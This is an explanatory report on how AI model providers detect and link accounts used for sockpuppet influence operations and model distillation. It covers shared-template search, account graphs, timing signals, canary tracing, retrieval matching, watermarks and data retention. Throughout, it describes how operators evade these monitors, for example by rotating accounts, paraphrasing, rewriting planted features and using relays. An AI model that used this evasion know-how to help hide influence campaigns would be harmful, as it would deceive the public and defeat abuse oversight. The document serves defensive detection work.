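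Every detector failed in the simulation. Even the detector that compares meaning scored only about 0.6 on a paraphrased campaign that it had found perfectly in the real data, and it wrongly flagged more than half of the ordinary channels. The detectors failed partly because the fake channels published more cover posts, but mainly because the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. They were so similar because a single model had written all their posts in response to the same news.

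Some ordinary channels in the simulation also repeated a campaign's claim in their own words, but only when the researchers put the campaign's posts into ordinary channels' feeds. In each of the two such runs with paraphrases, 11 of the roughly 65 channels that the detector wrongly flagged had repeated the claim. A detector based on meaning can therefore mistake people persuaded by a campaign for its members.

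TeleTwin tests finished posts, while a provider also has prompts and account records. But a provider that compares outputs shares a problem with the simulation. Its own models wrote all the outputs, so unrelated accounts can look alike. The problem may be smaller for a provider, because its customers ask about far more subjects than 100 news channels cover. But when thousands of customers ask about the same election on the same day, the outputs for honest customers could be very similar.

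### The shortage of labelled requests

An equivalent test for requests would need a large set of real prompts, reliably labeled to show which came from persona networks. Almost no such data is public. Providers have the prompts, but these contain customers' private text, and publishing an operator's prompts could teach others how to avoid detection. Public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, do not identify users who run fake accounts.

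Providers mostly publish case studies, as Anthropic did in September 2026. Readers can learn from these studies what some operators asked for, but they can't run a detector on the requests or compare them with similar requests from honest customers.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. Pramod and colleagues had one model, Gemma 4, write the agent's side of every conversation and another, Claude Opus 5, mark where the harm began. When a different model repeated the marking on 40 conversations, it chose exactly the same message as Claude Opus 5 in only 67.5% of them. Human reviewers would disagree too, especially about an agency with undisclosed clients.

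Labels can also go out of date when the rules change. A classifier trained on the accounts that Anthropic removed before the 2024 elections would learn to flag ordinary campaign leaflets, which the company now allows.

The most serious problem is that a provider knows only the operators it has caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 operators use a model and the provider has found 40 of them, all through a shared template. It trains a new classifier on some of these cases, and the classifier catches 90% of the 40. If the classifier catches only 10% of the other 60, who write every prompt from scratch, it catches 42 of the 100. The provider would have no way of knowing this and could honestly report a detection rate of 90%.

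The false positive rate is easier to estimate, but a useful estimate requires a very large test. If a detector flags none of 10,000 accounts that the provider has confirmed as innocent, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 false flags across one million accounts. Even if the detector also caught 90 of the 100 network accounts, about three-quarters of the accounts it flagged could be innocent.

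A provider could estimate how many operators it misses by having staff read a random sample of accounts that no detector flagged. But if only one account in 10,000 belongs to a persona network, staff would have to read the conversations of about 10,000 customers to find one. Sumers and colleagues consider human review of unflagged conversations impractical at the scale of modern AI services and a potential threat to privacy.

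## Linking accounts through shared templates and similar outputs

Once a provider has found one of an operator's accounts, it can use that account to look for the others. An operator who runs 20 personas through seven accounts is unlikely to write a new instruction for each persona, so the accounts tend to contain near-copies of the same text. The provider can extract that text, search for it in other accounts, compare the outputs, and check whether the matching accounts also share sign-up, payment or timing details.

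### Extracting and comparing templates

A prompt template consists of fixed wording and slots that change from request to request. One of the toll operator's accounts might send these two requests:

- "Write 4 short replies from annoyed residents about the bakery and blame the toll"
- "Write 6 short replies from annoyed residents about the buses and blame the toll"

Software lines up an account's requests, keeps the words that recur in nearly all of them and replaces the rest with placeholders. Here the template is "write [number] short replies from annoyed residents about the [topic] and blame the toll".

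To compare two texts, the software breaks each into overlapping word sequences. The first request contains 12 sequences of three words, starting with "write 4 short" and "4 short replies". If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

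The two requests share seven of 17 sequences, so their similarity is 0.41. Replacing the slots with markers raises it to 1. This replacement matters even more for reply farming. If the operator puts the same 14-word instruction before two unrelated 100-word posts, the full requests have a similarity of only about 0.06.

A provider with one million accounts and one template per account would have about 500 billion pairs to compare. The MinHash method makes the search manageable. It uses a hash function to turn each word sequence in a template into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence, then keeps only the smallest number. Each distinct sequence in the two templates combined is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the templates' minimums match only if the sequence that produces it appears in both. The probability of a match therefore equals the Jaccard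 similarity.

With 100 hash functions, each template becomes a list of 100 numbers. The software divides the list into *b* bands of *r* numbers, or rows, and treats two templates as candidates for a match if they agree on every number in at least one band. For a Jaccard similarity of *s*, the chance of agreeing on a whole band is *s*ʳ, so the chance that the templates become candidates is

P = 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

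The table gives this chance for 20 bands of five rows.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming candidates |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

If the operator changed "annoyed" to "angry" in a second account, the two templates would have a similarity of 0.6, and the search would pair them about 80% of the time. The software then calculates the exact similarity of each candidate pair and drops those below a cutoff. Even if every pair of unrelated templates had a similarity of 0.05, only about three million of the 500 billion pairs would need this check.

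### Paraphrased templates and similar outputs

MinHash misses a template that the operator has reworded. "Give me six brief comments by locals who are fed up with the buses, and say it's the toll's fault" shares no three-word sequence with the original, so the Jaccard similarity is 0. The embeddings of the two instructions would probably still be close together, as would those of a template and its translation if the embedding model is multilingual.

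However, embeddings lose details that can reveal copying. In the invented example of seven accounts asking for comments about electricity prices, every account's instruction misspelled "electricity" as "electrcity". Many customers might want such comments, but few would make that mistake, and correcting it would probably change the embedding very little. A close match in wording is therefore stronger evidence of a common source than a close match in meaning, which may only show that two customers want the same thing.

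A provider can use the same tools to group outputs. Sometimes the format of the outputs is more useful than their wording, as in the Bangladeshi case that Anthropic labels GTG-54006. One man in Gaibandha District used a script to request 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator each time. The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and he meant them for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

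The man generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. If he spread the batches evenly over his 29 accounts, each account would have only three or four. A search for similar wording might not connect a story about a student leader with one about a rival party, but every batch would contain the same number of headlines, stories and image prompts.

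Anthropic says the person running the accounts rotated them to avoid usage limits and detection, but it doesn't explain how it connected them. It lists the output format among the operation's indicators. It also expected him to open new accounts, and built detections based on his behaviour to catch those accounts.

### The account graph

Next, the provider combines these matches with its other records in an account graph. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that share something unusual, such as a template, a payment card or an IP address. Researchers use similar graphs to study social networks. Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe a framework by Pacheco and colleagues that links accounts with unexpectedly similar behaviour, such as sharing content or posting at nearly the same time.

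Rare matches should count for more than common ones. If *f* is the share of all accounts with a certain feature, the provider can give a link based on that feature the weight

w = log₂(1/*f*)

A template that ten out of a million accounts use has a weight of 16.6, and a sign-up week that one in 100 accounts shares has a weight of 6.6. The provider can add the two weights only if the features are independent.

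The provider then looks for dense groups, in which most pairs of accounts are linked. Seven accounts form 21 pairs, so a group with 18 links has a density of 0.86. Linking accounts through any chain of connections could group unrelated accounts together. For example, account A might share a template with B, and B might share a hotel's IP address with C, although A and C have nothing in common.

A graph based only on payment and network records would have missed the operation that Anthropic labels GTG-84006 and links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran. Its members shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but they used the same agent platform, "Viktor", and followed the same playbook in each of their separate workspaces. One member loaded the organisation's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for others to reuse.

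The members' output also replaced the Iranian protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the organisation's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Sincere supporters may use that version too, so it is better evidence of a shared cause than of a shared operator. Anthropic found that at least four of the people worked for official media outlets of the organisation's political front. The users mentioned a committee that approved content, which suggested central direction, but Anthropic could not verify how much control there was.

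### Expanding from a few known accounts

The structure of an agent's work can link sessions that share no account details. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, studied attackers who send malicious instructions to several AI agents belonging to different teams in one organisation. They recorded which tools each agent used, in what order and with what errors, as well as the timing of its actions and short character sequences in the prompts. Their similarity score for two sessions weighted tool use at 0.6, writing at 0.4 and timing at 0.

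The score separated same-campaign pairs of sessions from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.82. Detectors that judged each session separately did little better than chance. Park and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and made 70% of its sessions harmless, so persona networks hidden among ordinary customers could be much harder to link.

Timing proved more useful to Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, who compared activity across accounts instead of the pace of a single session. A program with eight workers and 40 accounts can keep at most eight accounts busy at once if each worker waits for an answer before sending another request. When one account falls idle, another soon becomes busy. If Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account *i*, the following ratio measures this turn-taking:

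R = Var(Σ Xᵢ) / Σ Var(Xᵢ)

For example, two accounts might each be busy half the time. If they always take turns, the total never varies and R is 0. If they are independent, R is 1, and if they are always busy together, R is 2.

Starting from 20% of a pool's accounts, Khilar ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several kinds of pool. The tests included a log of between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts. In that log, the method also found what appear to be two real relays, of 46 and 56 accounts, but a blind search for planted pools failed. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts looks just like a campaign. An operator who types a few dozen requests a day would probably leave too little data for the method.

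The content of requests can also help find the rest of a group when some of its accounts are already known. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) started with 30% of a planted campaign's accounts and recovered 96% to 100% of the full set by comparing the directions in which accounts' prompts differed from normal traffic. But the test used idealised thresholds and assumed the provider knew the campaign's size.

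### Evidence from model copying

The largest published examples of account linking involve distillation, in which a company trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the accounts to these companies using IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

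One prompt looked like an ordinary request for expert data analysis, but hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

In September, Anthropic described a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts handled nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. The operators' software added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic says only that the requests contained this prompt, while Khilar says it linked the accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

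These campaigns suggest that a provider can link thousands of accounts whose owners are trying to hide the connection. But the campaigns produce far more repetition than a persona network does. The toll operator's 20 personas might need only 100 requests a day in total.

Outsiders also can't check the links, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its figures for Alibaba have changed. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic earlier accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report covers a different but overlapping period, gives fewer accounts and does not explain the difference.

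### Tracing a persona back to an account

Investigators can also start with a persona they have seen online. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting a distinctive signal, or canary, in something an AI agent will read. An authorised investigator records when the agent read it and asks model providers to search their logs from that short period for the signal. If it appears in a request, the provider can identify the account that sent it.

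In the toll campaign, an investigator could reply to the invented nurse and mention a made-up reference code. If the operator's software passed the reply to a model, the code would appear in the provider's log. In the researchers' tests, exact codes worked almost perfectly when the operator did not filter the input.

Rewording can remove a code, so Chocron and colleagues also used combinations of ordinary features such as a topic, a tone or a page layout. The investigator secretly chooses *k* features from a longer list, and the provider reports any session in which a classifier finds at least *m* of them. They tested this on synthetic conversations, web pages and simulated hacking tasks, with five features each time.

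| Setting | Features required | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted test, the operator's software had the full list of possible features and rewrote every one it found. This worked best on conversations, where each feature appeared in few places. The rewriting also damaged the text. In a related test with nine features, the rewritten messages lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers.

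An error rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches if 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search period. Requiring six of nine features reduced the rate to 0.2%, or 20 false matches, but the search then found fewer of the marked conversations (79%). An investigator could instead repeat the original search with new features. If the errors were independent, about two of the unrelated conversations would match both times.

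The method connects one agent to one account. To link several accounts, an investigator would have to repeat it with different personas and check whether the results led to one account or to a group that the provider had already connected. Chocron and colleagues did not test this. The method also works only if the agent reads the marked text and the provider has kept the relevant logs.

### Strangers with the same template

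Two accounts can contain the same template because their owners copied it from a public prompt library or learned it in the same course. Anthropic found one influence operator who was building a course to teach the workflow to others. Students who used that operator's template might be running persona networks of their own, but the provider would be wrong to treat them all as one organisation.

Popular apps add their own hidden instructions to each customer's request. If an app asks customers to connect their own accounts at the model provider, thousands of unrelated accounts will appear to send the same template. The provider may recognise the name of a large app but not that of a small one.

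An honest agency can also produce a dense graph, because its seven employees may share a template, a payment card, an office network and working hours. The links correctly show that the accounts belong together, but not whether the work is deceptive.

Resellers cause false links in account records because their customers can share a payment method or an IP address with strangers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes this trade, which includes account farms, sellers of unused quotas, suppliers of fake credentials, and proxy servers that relay developers' requests through other accounts.

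Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for virus research. The relay's logins came through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In an earlier case, according to Anthropic, one proxy network controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder.

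Before a provider counts a relay's accounts as one persona network, it should separate their requests by template and subject. Otherwise, if one influence operator buys access through the relay, the relay's other customers could be mistaken for accomplices. The provider may still have good reason to ban the relay for unauthorised resale.

### How rare a template must be

A template is useful evidence only if few unrelated customers use it. Suppose a provider has found one of the seven accounts with the "electrcity" instruction and searches a million other accounts for the same template. Six matches belong to the operator, and the rest are innocent. The last column shows the result if the provider also requires matches to have signed up in the same week as the first account. All six of the operator's other accounts did, but only one in 100 innocent accounts did.

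| Innocent accounts with the template | Matches that belong to the operator | After also requiring the same sign-up week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 99% |
| 60 | 9% | 91% |
| 600 | 1% | 50% |
| 6,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

If a provider links accounts by template alone, the template must be about as rare as the network's accounts before even half of the matches are correct. Adding a second, independent feature lets the provider use a more common template. Sign-up week is not independent if the innocent matches are 600 students who all opened accounts in the week their course began. Filtering by it then removes none of them, and the share of correct matches stays at 1%.

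A template's length is a poor guide to its rarity. Thousands of people may copy a 500-word prompt from a popular website, while a short instruction with an odd misspelling may belong to one person. The provider can count the accounts that use a template and search the web for its text. It can also check whether use spread suddenly after a certain date, as it might after a course or a viral post. A public template should be treated as weak evidence that accounts are linked, even if only seven of the provider's customers have used it so far.

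Detection is harder when the provider has no known account to start from and searches for any unusually similar group. Khilar argues that the provider can spot a campaign this way only if it stands out more than every innocent group active that week. In tests on public chatbot conversations, one detector caught planted copying campaigns in 86% of weeks. But it also raised an alarm in 87% to 88% of weeks when three or ten accounts ran the same maths test, as a customer comparing models might. The planted campaigns made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test, and at shares of 2.5% or below, no detector was both sensitive and reliable.

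Khilar also gives a limit on any detector when innocent groups sometimes behave exactly like a campaign. If such a group appears in a week with probability π, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, the provider can catch at most α/π of campaigns. For example, if an honest agency's requests match the toll operator's in one week out of five, and the provider accepts a false alarm in one week out of 100, the provider can catch the operator at most 5% of the time. To do better, it needs evidence that distinguishes the operator from the agency, such as a matching set of posts on a social network under invented names.

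## Matching generated text with posts on social platforms

Shared templates can show that several accounts work together, but an honest agency's accounts also work together. To find out whether anyone is deceiving readers, a provider has to look for its model's text in public posts. Suppose the toll operator's account generated a complaint in the voice of a retired nurse. If the same words appear on X under the name of a nurse who does not exist, the provider has evidence that someone posted the model's text under a false name. Investigators can then check when the X account opened and what else it posted.

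### Fish Food

OpenAI used the name "Fish Food" for the ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, the Russian network on Telegram and X. The users typically prompted in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of this text appeared under Rybar's own name. The main user also generated batches of English comments, and OpenAI found exact matches for many of them on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar.

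A single prompt produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on six X accounts. OpenAI gives figures for the most and least viewed tweets.

| Tweet | Views | Followers of the account | Views per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | Over 150,000 | Over 600,000 | About 0.25 |
| Least viewed | 57 | 827 | 0.07 |

OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The same model wrote all the tweets, so the use of AI can't explain the difference in views. Follower counts may not fully explain it either, because the larger account had roughly 730 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views. Wording, timing or bought views could account for the rest, but two accounts are too few to tell.

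The pattern recurred on Telegram. Four accounts posted comments from one batch, and two of the posts quoted the other two. In August 2025, the user pasted an article from REST Media, an outlet that researchers had linked to Rybar, and asked for comments on it. Three channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article.

Several matches from one batch are much stronger evidence than a single match. Even if each of the seven tweets had a one-in-100 chance of matching a stranger's post, and the matches were independent, at least six would match only about seven times in a trillion. The matches would not be independent if six strangers had copied their tweets from the same public list.

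OpenAI placed Fish Food at the top of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because its content spread widely on social media. OpenAI did not see mainstream news outlets repeat the material. Outsiders can look at the tweets, but only OpenAI can confirm that one prompt produced them.

### Matches in Russian state media

In the case Anthropic labels GTG-24015, four Claude accounts did editorial work for Russian state media. Anthropic found exact matches for Claude's text in a post on Sputnik Africa's X account and in a post with about 2,090 views on a Telegram channel called "Sputnik Moldova 2.0". It also found headlines with slight variations at the news agency RIA Novosti, and at least one piece of broadcast copy that went on air.

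These matches helped connect the users, who had tried to hide their identities, to the outlets. Sputnik Africa publishes under its own name, so the matches did not expose a sockpuppet. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

Other pro-Kremlin publications republished the RIA Novosti article, so a search for its wording would find several outlets, some of which may have had no contact with the Claude user.

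### Exact, near and semantic matches

The simplest search looks for identical text, usually ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It misses a post if the operator has changed a single word, and it can miss one if only the punctuation has changed. In Trolling Stone, the campaign about the alleged cult leader, one published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version but lacked its em-dashes.

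Exact search can also find text that a stranger wrote by coincidence, especially if the text is short. As a rough model, suppose each word of a real comment about the toll has a one-in-eight chance of matching the corresponding word of a generated comment. The operator generates 400 comments, and the provider compares them with one million real ones of the same length, for a total of 400 million pairs.

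| Words in the comment | Chance that one pair matches | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 33,000 | 12,200 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.1 million | 190 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.4 |
| 15 | 1 in 35 trillion | 0.00001 |

The true number of accidental matches would probably be higher because people repeat slogans. Even a long sentence from a campaign poster could appear a thousand times.

A near-match search can find posts that were lightly edited after generation, for example by comparing three-word sequences, as a provider does with templates. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word article lowers the Jaccard similarity from 1 to 0.94, but the same change in a ten-word comment lowers it to 0.45. A cutoff low enough to catch the edited comment would also catch other short comments that share a stock phrase such as "enough is enough".

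A search by meaning can find a comment that the operator has completely reworded, but it also finds comments by residents who independently made the same complaint. Short comments contain few details that distinguish the two, so investigators can use the search only to collect candidates for a closer check.

### Looking up a post in the provider's records

A provider can also start with a suspicious post and check whether its own model wrote it. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed the method now known as retrieval-based detection. The provider stores every output, along with an embedding or an index of its words. When someone submits a post, software finds the most similar stored output. If **y**′ is the embedding of the post and **y**ᵢ is the embedding of output *i*, the score is

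score = maxᵢ cos(**y**′, **y**ᵢ)

The software reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The provider can limit the search to outputs from the days before the post appeared, which reduces accidental matches.

To test the method, Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that rewords text and reorders its content. The next table shows how many GPT-2 answers each method detected before and after the heaviest paraphrasing. The answers were about 300 tokens long (tokens are the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and each method wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

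| Method | Original answers | Paraphrased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by shared words | 100% | 97.8% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 100% | 87.7% |
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| DetectGPT, which analyses only the text | 74.9% | 7.6% |

The word search, which gave more weight to rare words, beat the search by meaning, perhaps because paraphrases tend to keep names and technical terms. The word search would be of little use for matching a Polish comment to the German text it was translated from.

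The database in that test held only 3,000 answers. With 15 million stored texts, the word search found 97.3% of paraphrased book-style passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style passages. A large provider produces far more text than that, and each additional output increases the chance of a false match.

The short length of social media posts is a bigger problem. When Krishna and colleagues cut the paraphrases to 20 words, the search found fewer than a quarter of them. Detection improved quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 words. The toll operator's replies of under 15 words would therefore be hard to find after paraphrasing, although exact search would still find unedited ones.

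Famous texts that a model has memorized can also cause false matches. If the model outputs the Gettysburg Address, for example, anyone's post of the speech would match the stored output.

The large advantage of retrieval over most detectors is that a stored output can lead to the account that requested it. But each provider can search only its own records, and no provider has records from an open-weight model running on an operator's computer. Storing outputs also creates a privacy risk, because someone with access to the search could submit guesses about what other customers had written. Krishna and colleagues suggest restricting access to trusted users and returning only a yes or no.

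### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to text as a model generates it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, contrasts watermarking with tracing unmarked text afterwards by its similarity to other text. It also notes that China, the EU and the United States have introduced labelling requirements for generated content.

In a common method, a secret key and the preceding text determine which tokens are "green" at each step. The green tokens make up a share γ of the model's vocabulary, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens, *g*, in a text of *n* tokens and calculate

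z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The result, *z*, is how many standard deviations the number of green tokens is above the number expected by chance. Suppose γ is 0.25 and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 50%. The operator then has another model rewrite the text, which lowers the share to 37.5%.

| Tokens in the text | z before rewriting | z after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
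| 50 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

A cutoff of 4 would wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000. It would detect the 300-token text even after rewriting but miss the 20-token comment, rewritten or not.

Recent watermarking studies have mostly tested texts longer than social media comments. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) examines passages of at least 300 tokens that a model has paraphrased up to eight times. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) adds watermarks to existing text by having a model reword it, which worked well on open-ended text such as books and Wikipedia articles. In *Temperature Matters* (2025), Youbi Idrissi, Millunzi and colleagues report that their watermark survives paraphrasing better than an earlier one.

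Without a watermark or stored outputs, edited text is even harder to detect. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) includes results for Fast-DetectGPT, an existing detector that analyses only the text. At a false positive rate of 5%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 40% of newly generated texts but only about 5% of human texts that a model had polished, which is no better than guessing.

An ordinary watermark shows which model wrote a text but not which customer requested it. A provider could give each account its own key but would then have to test every post against every key. With one million accounts and a false-positive rate of one in 30,000 per key, about 30 unrelated accounts would match each post. In Fish Food and GTG-24015, OpenAI and Anthropic describe matching the text itself rather than detecting a watermark.

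### Sharing leads between companies

A provider that finds a match can remove its own customer but not the accounts that posted the text, so it has to tell the platform, which may know about other accounts with the same owner. Platforms also alert providers, as when Meta told OpenAI about a Russian operation in Africa, and providers alert each other, as when OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan user. Outside researchers can contribute information that neither kind of company has. The group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the Central African case, and independently confirmed the identities of people involved.

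Companies call the clues they exchange indicators. Different indicators allow different searches, and each can mislead.

| Indicator | What the recipient can look for | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Social media account name | Other accounts with the same logins or devices | The account may have a new owner |
| Web domain or hosting identifier | Other sites with the same setup | Unrelated customers may share a hosting service |
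| Text sample | Copies and paraphrases | A stranger may have copied the text |
| Output format | Requests with the same structure | An honest business may use the same format |

Anthropic published a sample of the French agency's news sites, their hosting identifier, and the X accounts paired with those sites, and said a full list was available separately. It shared indicators from the Bangladeshi operation with the platforms that carried the videos. A text sample alone would have been of limited use to those platforms, because the operator turned the stories into audio and video. A platform would have had to transcribe the livestreams before comparing the words.

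AI companies already exchange information about risks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how the exchange works. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. The Forum says shared information has led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

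The agreement does not clearly cover sockpuppet networks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it concerns vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities "unique to frontier AI". The threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. The capabilities include help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. An influence operator who bypasses a model's safeguards might qualify, but one who only asks for 20 comments about a toll probably would not. X, TikTok and Telegram, where many of the posts in these cases appeared, are also not listed as participants.

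The Frontier Model Forum says companies may share less information if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or giving competitors an advantage, or if they are unsure what they may legally disclose. The Forum had to design its information exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including detecting threats and profiling the people behind them.

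The Forum plans to bring in more companies and develop shared safety tools, but does not mention a common database of generated text. Without one, a platform trying to trace a comment would have to ask each AI company separately. Companies could instead exchange hashes of whole texts, which would let a platform find exact copies without receiving the text. However, a platform could still work out a short comment by hashing likely wordings until one matched. An operator could also avoid a match by changing one character.

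### Who posted the text

Suppose a platform finds the invented nurse's comment four minutes after the model wrote it. The operator may have posted it or sent it to a freelancer who manages the account. If the nurse turns out to be real, she may have received the text from a campaign group and agreed with it, or copied it from someone else's post without knowing that a model wrote it. The wording is identical in all these cases, so the provider needs account records or messages to tell them apart.

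If a post appeared before the model produced the matching text, the user may have pasted in a stranger's comment and asked the model to correct or translate it. The output could then match the post even though the stranger never used the model. The provider can check for this by comparing the times of the post and the output and looking for the post in the user's prompt.

In Fish Food, OpenAI could not confirm how the comments reached the accounts on X and Telegram. The accounts sometimes also posted text that OpenAI's models had not written. They may have belonged to Rybar, or their owners may have bought text from it or received free suggestions. The account with over 600,000 followers could have belonged to a real supporter of Russia who accepted a ready-made tweet. OpenAI's matches show that the six accounts had a common source of text, but not that one person controlled them all.

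Shared content between two sets of posts is even weaker evidence. One X account in Tech and Tariffs, the Chinese campaign against American trade policy, posted a ChatGPT-generated cartoon. It also posted images of President Marcos that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had shared. OpenAI called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" between the operations, since anyone can copy an image from X.

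A match also provides little evidence of motive. OpenAI found that the Burke Institute's own Substack account posted replies that a ChatGPT user in Russia had generated. The replies typically asked readers to follow its channel. The match shows that the user's text reached the institute's account, but not whether the user was an employee, a contractor or someone directing the institute from outside.

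If a search finds nothing, the text may still be in use. The seventh Fish Food tweet may never have been published, or it may have appeared in a private group or on an account that X had already removed.

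## What data retention and privacy terms let providers monitor

A provider can match a post with its model's output only if it still has the output. It also needs old requests to compare templates or to review a month of an account's use. Whether it has these records depends on the customer's contract, the product and, since June 2026, the model.

### How long providers keep the text

When users of the Claude apps delete a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If users let Anthropic train models on their chats, it may also keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, but that copy is of little use for linking accounts.

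Businesses usually reach a model through an API, the interface that lets their own software send requests. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a limit of 30 days for text sent or received through the API. If a classifier flags a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, for both consumers and businesses. Anthropic could therefore hold a score for five years after deleting the text that explains it.

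OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. In 2025, OpenAI removed ChatGPT conversations within 30 days of users deleting them. That year, Google kept Gemini API text for 55 days to detect abuse and, by default, deleted Gemini app conversations after 18 months.

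| Service | Ordinary text | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Claude API with zero data retention | Not stored after the answer | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not stored after the answer | Normally not stored |

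Suppose the toll operator generates 20 comments a day through an API for 90 days, and a newspaper alerts the provider on the last day. The provider still has the 600 comments from the last 30 days, out of 1,800. If the newspaper alerts the provider a month after the operator stops, the provider has only what its classifiers flagged. An operator who uses a chat app and never clears the history leaves a longer record.

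### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to approved business customers, and not for their consumer apps. Anthropic approves each organisation separately.

Zero-retention arrangements don't cover some features because those features need storage to work. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps data from batch processing for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Batch processing lets a customer submit many requests together and collect the answers later, so an operator who ordered a thousand comments this way would leave a record even with zero retention. OpenAI's batch and file services don't qualify for zero retention either.

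Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, even if the customer has zero retention. OpenAI leaves such a customer's flagged content out of its logs, except for images that a scan identifies as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's exception applies only if a classifier flags the request. A request for 20 complaints about a toll probably wouldn't be flagged, but the Kenyan user's instruction to make tweets look spontaneous might be.

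OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models. It does this in one of two ways. Under Safety Retention, which is reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read text that classifiers have flagged. Under the other, OpenAI encrypts the stored text and keeps it from human reviewers unless the law requires a review. In both cases, OpenAI notifies the customer in writing beforehand, so an honest business can decide what to send, but the operator of a sockpuppet network would also know to leave.

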